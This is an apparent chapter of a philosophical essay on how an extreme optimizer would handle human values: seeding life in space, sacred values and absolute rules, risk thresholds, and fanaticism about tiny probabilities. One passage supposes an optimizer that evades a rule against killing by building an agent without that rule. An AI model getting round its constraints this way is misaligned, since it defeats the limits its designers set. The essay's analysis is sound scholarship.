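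Sivula's case for spreading life beyond Earth has four premises. Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some small stars shine for trillions. It is better for life to exist than not. Life may be rare in our galaxy. And humanity may destroy itself before it gets another chance to spread life. To support the second premise, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by Richard Routley, in which the last person alive could save fragments of life with some sacrifice but chooses not to. Her choice harms no other person, yet Sivula expects most of us to think she did wrong.

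The thought experiment supports saving some life but doesn't show how much is enough. Mautner suggests that seeding a few hundred systems would secure life while leaving hundreds of billions of stars pristine, which might satisfy a person who only wants life to continue. Suppose each seeded system has an independent 1% chance of developing lasting life. With 300 systems, the chance that all fail is about 5%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.004%. Most people would stop around there. But Mautner also describes a danger to all life as an infinite risk, and an agent that took this literally would always have a reason to seed another system.

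### The objection from wild animals

If microbes on a seeded planet evolve into animals that can feel, many of those animals may have terrible lives. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs in a season. In a stable population, only about two of a pair's offspring survive to replace them. If 1% of 10,000 eggs live long enough to feel anything, that is a hundred animals, nearly all of which starve, fall ill or get eaten before they grow up. Even if each young frog has a small moral weight, a galaxy of such planets could contain enormous suffering.

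Researchers still dispute whether suffering outweighs happiness in nature, and nobody knows whether evolution elsewhere would follow the same course. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* suggests that it might, because pain steers animals away from injury and predators, and some evidence suggests that punishment guides behaviour more effectively than reward. Natural selection would therefore tend to produce suffering again. The paper adds that seeding life is hard to reverse, whereas people who wait can still change their minds.

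One reply is that anyone who opposes new wildlife on these grounds should also want to get rid of the wildlife we have. The paper calls this the "logger argument" and answers that a person can condemn conceiving a child in order to abandon it without wanting to kill orphans. That answer works for people who think killing is wrong in itself or that wild animals want to live. But if wild lives are bad on balance, an optimizer whose value function counts only pleasure and suffering would still have a reason to eliminate existing wildlife.

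Sandberg writes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that if natural evolution produces more suffering than happiness, it is better to leave a planet "a dead rock". Rolston might also leave that planet alone, but to protect the rock itself. They would disagree about grinding it up for building material, which would destroy the rock but hurt no animal.

In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) recommend a temporary moratorium on directed panspermia until people can predict its long-term results. Centauri Dreams reports their estimate that the expansion of space carries about three galaxies, with roughly a billion potentially habitable planets, out of reach each year. Waiting a thousand years would lose only 3,000 of 20 billion galaxies, or 0.000015%, which seems a small loss in exchange for learning whether the project would be a disaster.

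### Replies from people who value more than welfare

Sivula sketches the reply that a galaxy with life is better as a whole, even if it contains more suffering than happiness. He adds that this reply will persuade only people who place very high value on the existence of life. How much life they should want depends on how that value adds up across planets. Let L be the value of life on one planet, S the badness of the suffering there, and n the number of planets with life.

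- If each living planet adds the same value, the total is n × (L − S). The best number of living planets is as many as possible if L is greater than S, and zero if it is smaller.
- If what matters is that life exists somewhere, the total is L − n × S. One living planet is enough, and each further planet only adds suffering.

Someone can think life is immensely valuable and still oppose filling the galaxy with it. They might want life on a few extra planets in case it died out on the first, but not on billions.

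Other people place the value in species or ecosystems. Rolston (1993), in *Rights and Responsibilities on the Home Planet*, treats species populations and ecosystems as appropriate units of survival. On such a view, the early deaths of most tadpoles may be part of how a frog population stays healthy and adapted. This is a good reason not to judge a pond only by its dead tadpoles. But tadpoles, unlike species, may be able to feel pain, and *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* sees a lack of compassion in creating animals for something that doesn't improve how their lives feel to them.

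People who value wildness can argue that humans have no business managing the lives of wild animals, whose communities should govern themselves. This may be a strong argument for leaving existing animals alone, but it gives little support to seeding life, because without seeding there would be no new animals to leave alone.

Some people who value wildness would reject seeding a planet because humans would have started the life there. Robert Elliot, whose work Sivula discusses, doubts that environmental engineering can restore the value of nature, and a seeded planet might lack that value for the same reason. Sivula asks whether we would value Earth's biosphere less if we learned that aliens had seeded it. Most of us probably wouldn't, which suggests that a few billion years of unplanned evolution can make up for a planned beginning.

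### What people who value nature would have to decide

Wild places on Earth are scarce and shrinking, so a person who wants one good example of each kind of wild place and a person who wants as many wild places as possible will usually support the same campaigns. An optimizer would act very differently depending on which of these two goals it pursued.

| What the person values | What would satisfy her |
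|---|---|
| Wild nature exists somewhere | One preserved Earth |
| Life continues | Perhaps a few hundred seeded systems |
| An untouched example of each kind of world survives | A small share of worlds, if there aren't too many kinds |
| Most of nature stays untouched | A fixed share of everything, such as seven eighths |
| Every untouched world counts | Leaving all of them alone |
| Every living world counts | Life on every possible planet |

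The first three wishes are satiable if the person doesn't treat the end of life as infinitely bad. The wish for most of nature to stay untouched is bounded, since the untouched share can't exceed 100%. But it isn't satiable, because keeping seven eighths of 20 billion galaxies untouched means setting aside 17.5 billion of them. The last two wishes are linear if each additional world counts as much as the one before.

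A person could test whether her wish to leave space untouched is satiable by imagining that humanity has already set aside a billion galaxies forever. Someone then offers to set aside another billion if she gives up one wild valley on Earth. If she refuses because a billion galaxies are plenty, her wish is satiable. If she accepts, she may value each further galaxy, and she can then ask how many valleys she would give up. She can test her love of living nature in the same way, using galaxies full of forests instead of untouched ones.

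She would also have to decide whether she cares about the state of the universe or about how people behave in it. She might think it wrong to blow up Tycho without thinking that a universe with more intact craters is better. An agent that followed a rule against destroying craters could ignore what happened in other galaxies, but one that wanted as many intact craters as possible might send probes to all 20 billion galaxies to keep everyone else out.

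## Purity rules, sacred values and absolute prohibitions

A rule against blowing up craters restricts what a person may do without requiring changes to the rest of the universe. Many moral rules are similar. For example, people refuse to eat dogs or sell their votes, and refusing uses no resources. Whether following such rules would still take few resources under extreme optimization depends on how the optimizer interprets them.

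### Purity and sacredness

According to moral foundations theory, developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, moral judgement draws on several separate concerns, which in the best-known version are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Under purity norms, some acts are degrading or unclean even if they hurt nobody. In one of Haidt's test cases, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. Many people condemn this but struggle to name a victim.

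Critics such as the psychologist Kurt Gray doubt that concern about purity is separate from concern about harm. They argue that people who condemn such acts usually perceive some harm, perhaps to the soul or to society. They also object that the test cases are weird as well as impure, which makes it hard to tell what people dislike about them. If the critics are right, someone who learned that an act was harmless might stop objecting to it, whereas someone who thought impurity was bad in itself would still object.

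A sacred value is one that a community treats as infinitely important, so its members refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls trading a sacred value for an ordinary one a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off. In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, Robert could spend $1,000,000 on the transplant or on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' pay. In the tragic version, he had one liver and two equally sick boys. The stories also varied in whether he decided quickly or after long thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Each participant read one of the eight stories and rated it on seven-point scales, which the researchers combined into an outrage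 score.

In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.45 when he saved Johnny. The time he took also mattered, and its effect depended on the type of choice:

| Average outrage | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| A life against money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| A life against a life | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Study participants admired a decision-maker for thinking carefully about which of two boys to save, but resented him for thinking carefully about whether saving a boy was worth a million dollars. An extreme optimizer puts every outcome on one scale, as he did with the boy and the money. Someone with sacred values might therefore object to how it decides, even if she liked its decisions.

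Communities disagree about what is sacred. In another of the experiments, trade in votes, organs and adoption rights angered liberal, conservative and socialist students but hardly bothered the libertarians, of whom there were only 12.

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) uses the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade off against others. It suggests that these values express absolute rules about actions, not consequences. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes some of the evidence. People with a protected value for forests say that they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect any trees. They are also less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save other forests.

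### From a rule to a mandate

Under an agent-relative rule, each person aims not to do the forbidden thing herself, whereas under an agent-neutral rule everyone shares the aim of making it as rare as possible, whoever does it.

Robert Nozick drew on this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which the goal is to minimize total rights violations. This goal could justify punishing an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill several people. Nozick preferred to treat rights as side constraints, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of fewer violations.

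In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney distinguishes a goal from a true constraint by asking whether it would be right to break the rule once to prevent several later breaches. If so, the rule works as a goal, since a true constraint would still forbid the first breach. Tarsney thinks a constraint against lying forbids a person to tell one lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies herself later.

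Suppose people learn to grow human muscle from a few donated cells, and Vera thinks eating it is vile, though it harms nobody. An optimizer that adopted her rule against eating it could interpret that rule in several ways.

| Interpretation | What the optimizer would do |
|---|---|
| I must not serve this meat | Never serve it, and pursue its other goals |
| I should serve it as rarely as possible over my whole existence | Serve one portion now if that prevents it from serving five later |
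| Everyone should eat it as rarely as possible | Police every inhabited world in reach, and serve one portion if that prevents two elsewhere |

Under the last interpretation, value increases linearly with the number of meals avoided, so the optimizer has a reason to send probes to every reachable galaxy, as it would to protect craters. It might also favor an empty universe, where nobody exists to break the rule. Such a universe gets a perfect score, as it does under strict negative utilitarianism.

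Vera would probably be horrified by this. The evidence is mixed on whether protected values concern people's own acts, but the evidence that they do suggests that many others would be horrified too. *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, a study of environmental choices, found that protected values came with a felt duty to act more often than with a prohibition. A duty to protect some forests is far from a duty to prevent every felling in the universe, but it is closer to one than a ban on felling trees oneself is.

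### Caring how strangers live

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a little personal freedom can conflict with giving people what they all prefer. His liberty condition lets each person decide between at least two outcomes that differ only in her own private life. His Pareto condition counts one outcome as better than another if everybody prefers it.

Sen's example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two men, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude read it.

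| Preference | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

- Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so it is better that nobody reads it.
- Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, so it is better that Lewd reads it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so it is better that Prude reads it.

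The three results form a cycle, so whichever outcome society chooses, another is better. The cycle arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. If each cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book and neither man would object.

Preferences of this kind can be about events anywhere in the universe. Suppose wedding guests in a distant galaxy eat Vera's forbidden meat, and each portion gives a guest one unit of satisfaction. Ten billion people on Earth weakly share Vera's distaste, and each portion frustrates each of them by a millionth of a unit, or 10,000 units in total. An optimizer that adds up everyone's satisfied preferences would therefore forbid the custom throughout that galaxy, however many guests enjoyed it. It would do so even if nobody on Earth ever heard about the weddings, because on many versions of preference-satisfactionism a preference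 can be frustrated without its holder knowing.

This depends on distaste growing with every portion. If people on Earth minded only that the custom existed, and their total distaste stayed at 10,000 units no matter how often anyone followed it, the enjoyment of 10,001 guests would outweigh it. If Vera's preference had lexical priority, so that no amount of enjoyment could outweigh it, she alone could veto the weddings.

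The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding preferences about other people's lives from the calculation. This would protect the wedding guests, but it would also discard Vera's wish that nobody in that galaxy be a slave. A defender of the proposal can reply that the slaves' own preferences already count against slavery. Vera may still complain that the optimizer has ignored one of her deepest moral convictions because it concerns other people's lives.

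### When any risk is too much

An absolute rule has lexical priority over ordinary benefits, so no benefit can justify breaking it. This is clear enough when people know which acts would break the rule. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asks what to do when an act has only some probability of breaking the rule. He considers three answers and finds problems with all of them.

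| When the rule forbids an act | Problem |
|---|---|
| Whenever there is any chance of a violation | Almost every act carries some chance |
| Only when a violation is certain | Almost nothing is certain, so the rule never applies |
| When the chance exceeds a threshold | Acts that are permissible separately can be forbidden together |

Under the strictest interpretation, an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid every act, because any act might break a promise that the person has forgotten. If the optimizer has to do something, it could choose the act with the lowest chance of a violation, but then the rule would decide everything it does.

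In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith shows how a rule that puts deaths before headaches can end up ignoring headaches. The rule gives each option one score for deaths and another for headaches, and uses the headache score only to break ties in the death score. A doctor following it will choose the safest drug. This works better than giving a death infinite negative value, because infinity multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinity, so a drug with a 20% chance of killing a patient would be rated no worse than one with a one in 100 million chance. But exact ties are rare, so headaches almost never count. If driving to a pharmacy has a one in 100 million chance of killing someone, the rule forbids the trip however many headaches the painkillers would cure. An optimizer using the same method would use up a whole galaxy to reduce the chance of a violation from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻³¹.

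The same happens with goods that supposedly outrank all others. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. Huemer points out that nearly anyone, given enough training and money, has at least a tiny chance of producing a masterpiece. If every such chance takes priority, all charitable donations should go to art rather than to improving lives that are barely worth living.

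People who call a value absolute often make exceptions to it. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether they would approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause allergic reactions or extinctions. Some participants had what Baron and Leshner call a protected value: they said that a particular harm was unacceptable at any level of risk. When the benefit was certain, they still approved the wheat in 43% of the cases involving that harm if its chance was one in 10 million, and in 7.5% if it was one in 10. Where people had no protected value, the approval rates were 86% and 34%. Baron and Leshner describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggest that people have a violation of a certain size and probability in mind when they call a value absolute. An optimizer that took their words literally would give these values far more weight than the people themselves do.

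### Thresholds and many small risks

A probability threshold seems to fit this behaviour. Jackson and Smith (2006) raise the main objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and only a sniper can stop them. Under her moral theory, she should shoot a skier who means to kill but must never shoot an innocent one, and she can't tell which they are. Suppose the threshold is a 10% chance of shooting an innocent person, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. She should then shoot each skier, considered separately, but she must not shoot both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%.

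The problem grows with the number of decisions. Huemer considers a court system that convicts people only if their chance of being innocent is a thousandth of the permitted risk of punishing an innocent person. With a threshold of 10%, that is one in 10,000. After about 1,050 convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 10%, and after a million it is close to 100%. If the threshold applies to the combined risk, a large society can hardly punish anyone. If each juror counts only the risks she has taken herself, the standard of proof depends on which trials she has already sat on.

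*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) defends the threshold view. One version applies the threshold separately to each potential victim, so a court system may continue as long as no particular person faces too high a risk. Huemer objects with the case of a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. With a 10% threshold, the rule forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each civilian has only a 10% chance of dying.

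Tarsney offers a way to derive a threshold instead of picking one. A man thinks he may have promised to help a friend paint her house, but he would rather watch a game. Keeping a promise ranks above any ordinary benefit, and breaking one ranks below any ordinary cost. If the probability that he promised is p, painting has a probability p of being the best possible result, and the game has a probability 1 − p of being only an enjoyable afternoon. When p is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some, so he should paint. The 50% threshold in this case would be far too lax for a judge who may be sentencing an innocent person, and Tarsney leaves room for stricter principles.

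Tarsney's answer to the skier problem is to judge each choice separately and never add up the risks. The sniper may then shoot both skiers with separate shots. But if her only option were one bullet that would hit both, she would face a single choice with a 17% risk, and shooting would be forbidden. Tarsney admits this is extremely counterintuitive.

How much an extreme optimizer is allowed to do depends heavily on whether it adds up risks or judges them separately. Suppose that settling a star system has a one in a billion chance of wrongly killing one innocent person. If the optimizer judges each settlement separately, it could settle all 10²² systems and should expect to kill about ten trillion innocent people. If it instead stops when the total chance of killing anyone reaches 10%, it could settle only about 105 million systems, roughly one in 10¹⁴.

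Another proposal keeps lexical priority but ignores extremely small risks. Chad Lee-Stronach defends it in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), and Martin Smith develops it further. It would allow the drive to the pharmacy. An agent that ignores anything less likely than one in 50 million can also hand a friend a pill from a pile of 100 million, one of them poisoned, without considering the poison. But if the agent lists each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the limit, and it has nothing left to consider. Smith therefore suggests judging which risks to ignore by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of how improbable.

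### Banning the best goods

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future society could be broadly liberal and still ban its most valuable goods. It might ban them as unnatural or as a threat to order, much as nearly every country now bans most recreational drugs. Its citizens might be content and never suspect that anything was missing.

If value is linear, the loss from a ban depends on how good the best permitted alternative is. The ban reduces the achievable value by 10% if that alternative yields 90% as much value per unit of energy as the best banned good, and by 99.9% if it yields a thousandth as much. The most valuable things an advanced civilization could make are likely to seem strange, because nobody has experienced anything like them. A rule against the unnatural might therefore exclude those things while permitting millions of familiar pleasures.

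A supporter of the ban can reply that the worst mistakes would also look strange, because whatever scores highest on a slightly wrong value function will probably look nothing like a human life. The ban gives the most protection when the optimizer's value function is wrong, but it also gives up the most value if that function is right. A temporary ban, like the proposed moratorium on directed panspermia, might keep much of that protection while giving up little value.

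People who want purity everywhere would worry about common-sense utopia, because it lets its citizens do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and some of them would surely do what a purist finds vile. On some capped theories of value, even a small amount of such conduct could spoil an otherwise excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that, on conservative and religious views, technological progress could unravel traditional and virtuous ways of life.

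### Why an optimizer might need prohibitions

A rule against killing people would stop an optimizer from replacing humanity with hedonium, however large the gain in total happiness, and even if the optimizer was badly wrong about what happiness is worth. Baron and Leshner describe a related argument, which utilitarians have made since Mill, that exceptions to a good rule may be so rare and so hard to recognise that people do better never to make them. Most political terrorists, for example, believe they serve the greater good, but in hindsight almost none of them did.

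Rules about one's own conduct also have milder results when people take them to extremes. In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, Scott Alexander jokes that following rules to the limit would make everyone a libertarian. Many people would dislike a libertarian world, but humans would still live in it, unlike a universe filled with drugged rats.

Huemer would avoid the paradoxes of risk by giving every rule a large but finite weight and multiplying it by the probability of a violation. This works well for courts and charities. If wrongly killing one person counts as much as losing a billion good lives, the rule is close to an absolute ban at human scale. But an optimizer that could gain a galaxy by killing one person would do it, because a galaxy has room for far more than a billion good lives. To restrain such an agent, a prohibition must either have infinite weight or act as a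 constraint that isn't weighed against other values. Either way, it then needs an answer to the paradoxes of risk.

Vera can keep her rule by refusing the meat herself, without wanting to stop the other wedding guests from eating it. Similarly, a man can take his promises seriously without trying to maximize the number of kept promises in the universe, and nobody accuses him of inconsistency.

An optimizer can get around a rule that covers only its own conduct by building other agents. If it is forbidden only to kill, it could build a machine without that rule and let the machine kill. The optimizer's designers could extend the rule to whatever its creations foreseeably do. But an optimizer that had settled a billion galaxies would then be responsible for nearly everything that happened in them, and it would have to police them all to avoid breaking the rule.

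## Tiny probabilities of enormous value

An absolute rule can dominate an agent's decisions because even a tiny chance of breaking it outweighs every ordinary benefit. A tiny chance of an enormous gain can have a similar effect on a person who has no absolute rules and gives nothing infinite weight. If there is no limit to how much good can be at stake, that chance can outweigh all the good she could do for certain.

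### Why expected value leads to fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any sure finite good, however great, is worse than some tiny chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it by comparing two options:

- Safe: value v for certain.
- Risky: value V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise.

Fanaticism is true if, for every v and every ε above 0, some finite V makes the risky option better.

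The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The safe option has an expected value of v, and the risky one has an expected value of ε × V. Someone who always chooses the highest expected value therefore takes the risk whenever V is greater than v/ε. If value has no upper limit, such a V always exists, so she is a fanatic. If value has an upper limit M, she isn't, because a sure v greater than ε × M beats every gamble with a probability ε of success.

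In Wilkinson's main example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research on running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued that, in a universe with the right structure, computation could go on forever on a finite amount of energy. Wilkinson accepts that our universe probably lacks that structure, but there is some tiny chance that the donation would lead to infinitely many blissful lives. If every extra life adds the same value, the research has the higher expected value even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰.

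The choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future has the same form. On a linear view, any chance better than about one in 10²² would justify the gamble. This threshold exists because the reachable universe is finite, so it disappears for anyone who gives even slight credence to physics that would allow an infinite future.

Most people think the donor should buy the bednets. Wilkinson answers that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings suggest that people often treat small chances as zero when they shouldn't. They are weaker evidence against the judgment of somebody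 who understands that the chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰ and still prefers to save a life.

### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 dialogue by Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic powers to repay him many times over. Suppose Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and thinks the chance that the mugger will keep his word is one in 10¹⁶. A promise of 10¹⁷ happy days then has an expected value of ten days, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal lowers his estimate, the mugger can promise more days.

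Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. If the chance of receiving N days is never more than 1/(2N), the offer is never worth more than half a day, and he keeps his wallet. If the chance falls more slowly, for instance in proportion to 1/√N, a large enough promise will still be worth more than the wallet. Nobody knows how fast the chance should fall, and a person can hardly tell a chance of one in 10¹⁶ from one in 10¹⁹.

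*How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) proposes a reply that keeps standard decision theory and starts from the idea that there could be many muggers. If Pascal keeps his wallet, he also has some tiny chance of an enormous reward, perhaps from a stranger who pays people for refusing. If such chances are about equal whether he keeps the wallet or hands it over, they cancel out.

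Both replies are about whether Pascal should believe the mugger's offer is worth much. Fanaticism is a view about how to choose once the probabilities are given, so a person could refuse every mugger and still be a fanatic about a lottery with known odds.

### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that fanaticism is hard to avoid even for people who don't maximize expected value. In one example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new tickets, each with ten times the years and 0.999 times the probability of the last.

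| Trades made | Chance that the ticket works | Years of happy life if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 99.9% | 10 |
| 693 | just under 50% | 10⁶⁹³ |
| 4,603 | just under 1% | 10⁴⁶⁰³ |
| 13,809 | just under one in a million | 10¹³⁸⁰⁹ |
| 50,000 | about 1.9 × 10⁻²² | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ |

Each trade multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99, but a woman who makes all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Her final chance of surviving is about one in 5.3 × 10²¹, consistent with Beckstead and Thomas's figure of less than one in 10²¹.

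Every theory of how to rank such gambles has at least one of these features:

- It is reckless: it recommends giving up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. This is very nearly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism.
- It is timid: at some point it permits refusing a slightly lower chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes.
- It is non-transitive: it can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

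The proof uses a series of tickets, each with a slightly lower probability of winning a larger prize. A finite number of small reductions can bring the probability from 1 down to any level above 0. Unless a theory is timid, a large enough increase in the prize more than makes up for each reduction, so each ticket is better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which makes the theory reckless.

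Beckstead and Thomas find all three features deeply unpalatable. They say least about non-transitivity, which other philosophers have discussed at length. Its best-known problem is that a person who prefers each ticket to the one before it, but prefers the first to the last, might pay to swap the last ticket for the first and then start again.

Timidity may seem tolerable when the prize is years of life, since few people long to live for 10⁵⁰⁰ years. In *Summary*, a short account of the paper, Francis therefore changes the prize to the number of other people saved. A timid theory would at some point allow a rescuer to pass up saving ten times as many people because the chance of success was 0.1% lower.

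The trilemma also applies to suffering. A reckless person would accept many years of certain agony to avoid a tiny chance of a far longer one. A timid theory would sometimes allow a person to accept any increase in the length of a possible agony to make it slightly less likely. Beckstead and Thomas find this even harder to believe than timidity about good things, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad.

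### Why events in ancient Egypt might matter

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than turning down a good trade. Suppose a woman thinks that a one-in-a-billion chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. If she thinks that the same chance of a large enough prize is better than saving one person for certain, she reverses her verdict when the stakes are multiplied by 1,000. If she thinks that no prize at those odds beats any sure benefit, even a trivial one, she avoids the reversal. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as we like, where no prize at the lower one beats a trivial benefit at the higher one. A chance of curing one headache would be at least as good as a very slightly lower chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰ people.

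Wilkinson assumes that each life saved adds the same amount of value, so the reversal won't trouble someone who thinks the thousandth adds less than the first.

His main argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Philosophers have long used a similar argument against the view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare. On that view, whether a couple today should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because a happy past raises the average that the child's welfare would have to exceed. It seems absurd that the couple should need to learn about ancient Egypt to make this decision.

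The argument for fanaticism uses a principle called stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. According to the principle, the dominating option is better. Many theorists who reject expected value accept this.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) gives a simple version of the argument that works even with small numbers. A rescuer can save one person for certain or take a 10% chance of saving eleven. Other people are attempting a separate rescue in a distant galaxy that she can't affect. By coincidence, they will save nobody if her gamble would succeed. Otherwise, they are equally likely to save any number from one to ten.

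| Total saved in both galaxies | Chance if she saves one for certain | Chance if she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 100% | 100% |
| At least 2 | 90% | 91% |
| At least 6 | 54% | 55% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 19% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Gambling stochastically dominates, so it is better. If the distant rescue is irrelevant to her choice, gambling must also be better when no such rescue takes place. The same argument works for any probability. For a chance of one in a million, the distant rescue needs a million possible sizes, and a prize of 1,000,001 lives is enough. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and rejects fanaticism must therefore sometimes let the fate of distant strangers affect their choices.

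Wilkinson's version doesn't require the coincidence. If a person's uncertainty about how much good there was in ancient Egypt is spread widely enough, it can have the same effect even when it has nothing to do with her gamble. Wilkinson then moves the example to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to learn. If years of digging settled exactly how well life went there, she would conclude, whatever the findings, that the gamble was no better than the sure thing. Until then, she has to rank the gamble higher while knowing that she would change her mind if she learned the facts.

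### Russell's objection and Wilkinson's answer

Russell found that the general principle behind the two-galaxy argument leads to a contradiction. His proof uses the St Petersburg game, in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 units if this happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Even a player who had just won 2⁴⁰ units would therefore have reason to swap them for another game.

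Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* sets out a simple form of the objection. The game determines a number of people to save, and a separate coin determines which option saves them. Option A saves that many people if the coin lands heads, and nobody if it lands tails. Option B does the opposite. The two options are equally good because they give the same chances of the same results. Now suppose that people in a distant galaxy will save exactly as many people as option A would, whatever we choose.

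| Total saved | Chance with A | Chance with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The chances of all larger totals are also equal, so B is now better by stochastic dominance. An event that nobody here can affect has broken the tie. Stochastic dominance is therefore incompatible with the claim that unaffected events never matter, and an argument for fanaticism can't rely on both.

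He also objects to the argument about the Indus Valley, which assumes that an option can't be better if learning the answer to some question would show that it isn't better, whatever the answer was. Fanaticism conflicts with this assumption. If one of two independent St Petersburg games pays slightly more at every stage, it is better by stochastic dominance. But every prize it can pay is finite, so once its prize is known, whatever it is, the other game is worth more.

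Wilkinson replies with a weaker principle, that distant events are irrelevant if they are statistically independent of the options. The distant rescue in Russell's objection is perfectly correlated with option A, so the weaker principle doesn't apply to it. Uncertainty about ancient Egypt is normally independent of what people do today, so the principle still applies there and the argument for fanaticism still works.

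Anyone who uses the weaker principle to defend fanaticism needs a reason to accept it that doesn't also support the stronger one. One possible reason is that if the background is independent of the two options, learning how it turned out only adds the same amount to every outcome of both, so their ranking should stay the same. This reasoning is natural, but it supports far more than fanaticism. Wilkinson shows that the weaker principle and stochastic dominance together imply nearly all the rankings of expected value theory, so a person who doubts those rankings has a reason to doubt the principle. Russell, who is not sure whether fanaticism is true, thinks that weakening such principles to avoid contradictions may be a sign that something is wrong with the ideas behind them.

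### Infinite expectations

The St Petersburg game is a problem for all fanatics, including those who don't use expected value. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar game can be built for any fanatic by making the prizes grow fast enough. The fanatic must then either accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible prizes, or reject the even more basic principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

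A fanatic who prefers a tiny chance of an enormous finite good to a smaller one that is certain should also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization at the limits of technology that is almost certain, correctly, that infinite value is impossible. It could use its resources to build a finite utopia. If its people were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all of those resources to research into infinite value instead, and continue for as long as any doubt remained.

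Infinite expected values can also hide real differences between gambles. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game always pays one unit more than the St Petersburg game, but both have an infinite expected value. In 2025 Ord proposed evaluating infinite sums with hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of many sizes. The Petrograd game can then have a value about one unit higher. But the St Petersburg game is still worth more than any prize it can pay, and an ordinary chance of an infinite value still outweighs every finite good.

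### Ignoring small chances

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends ignoring outcomes with very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter. Monton argues that a person lives only once and makes too few choices to expect to win a one-in-a-billion gamble. This is his reply to the common argument that maximizing expected value leads to good results over many independent choices.

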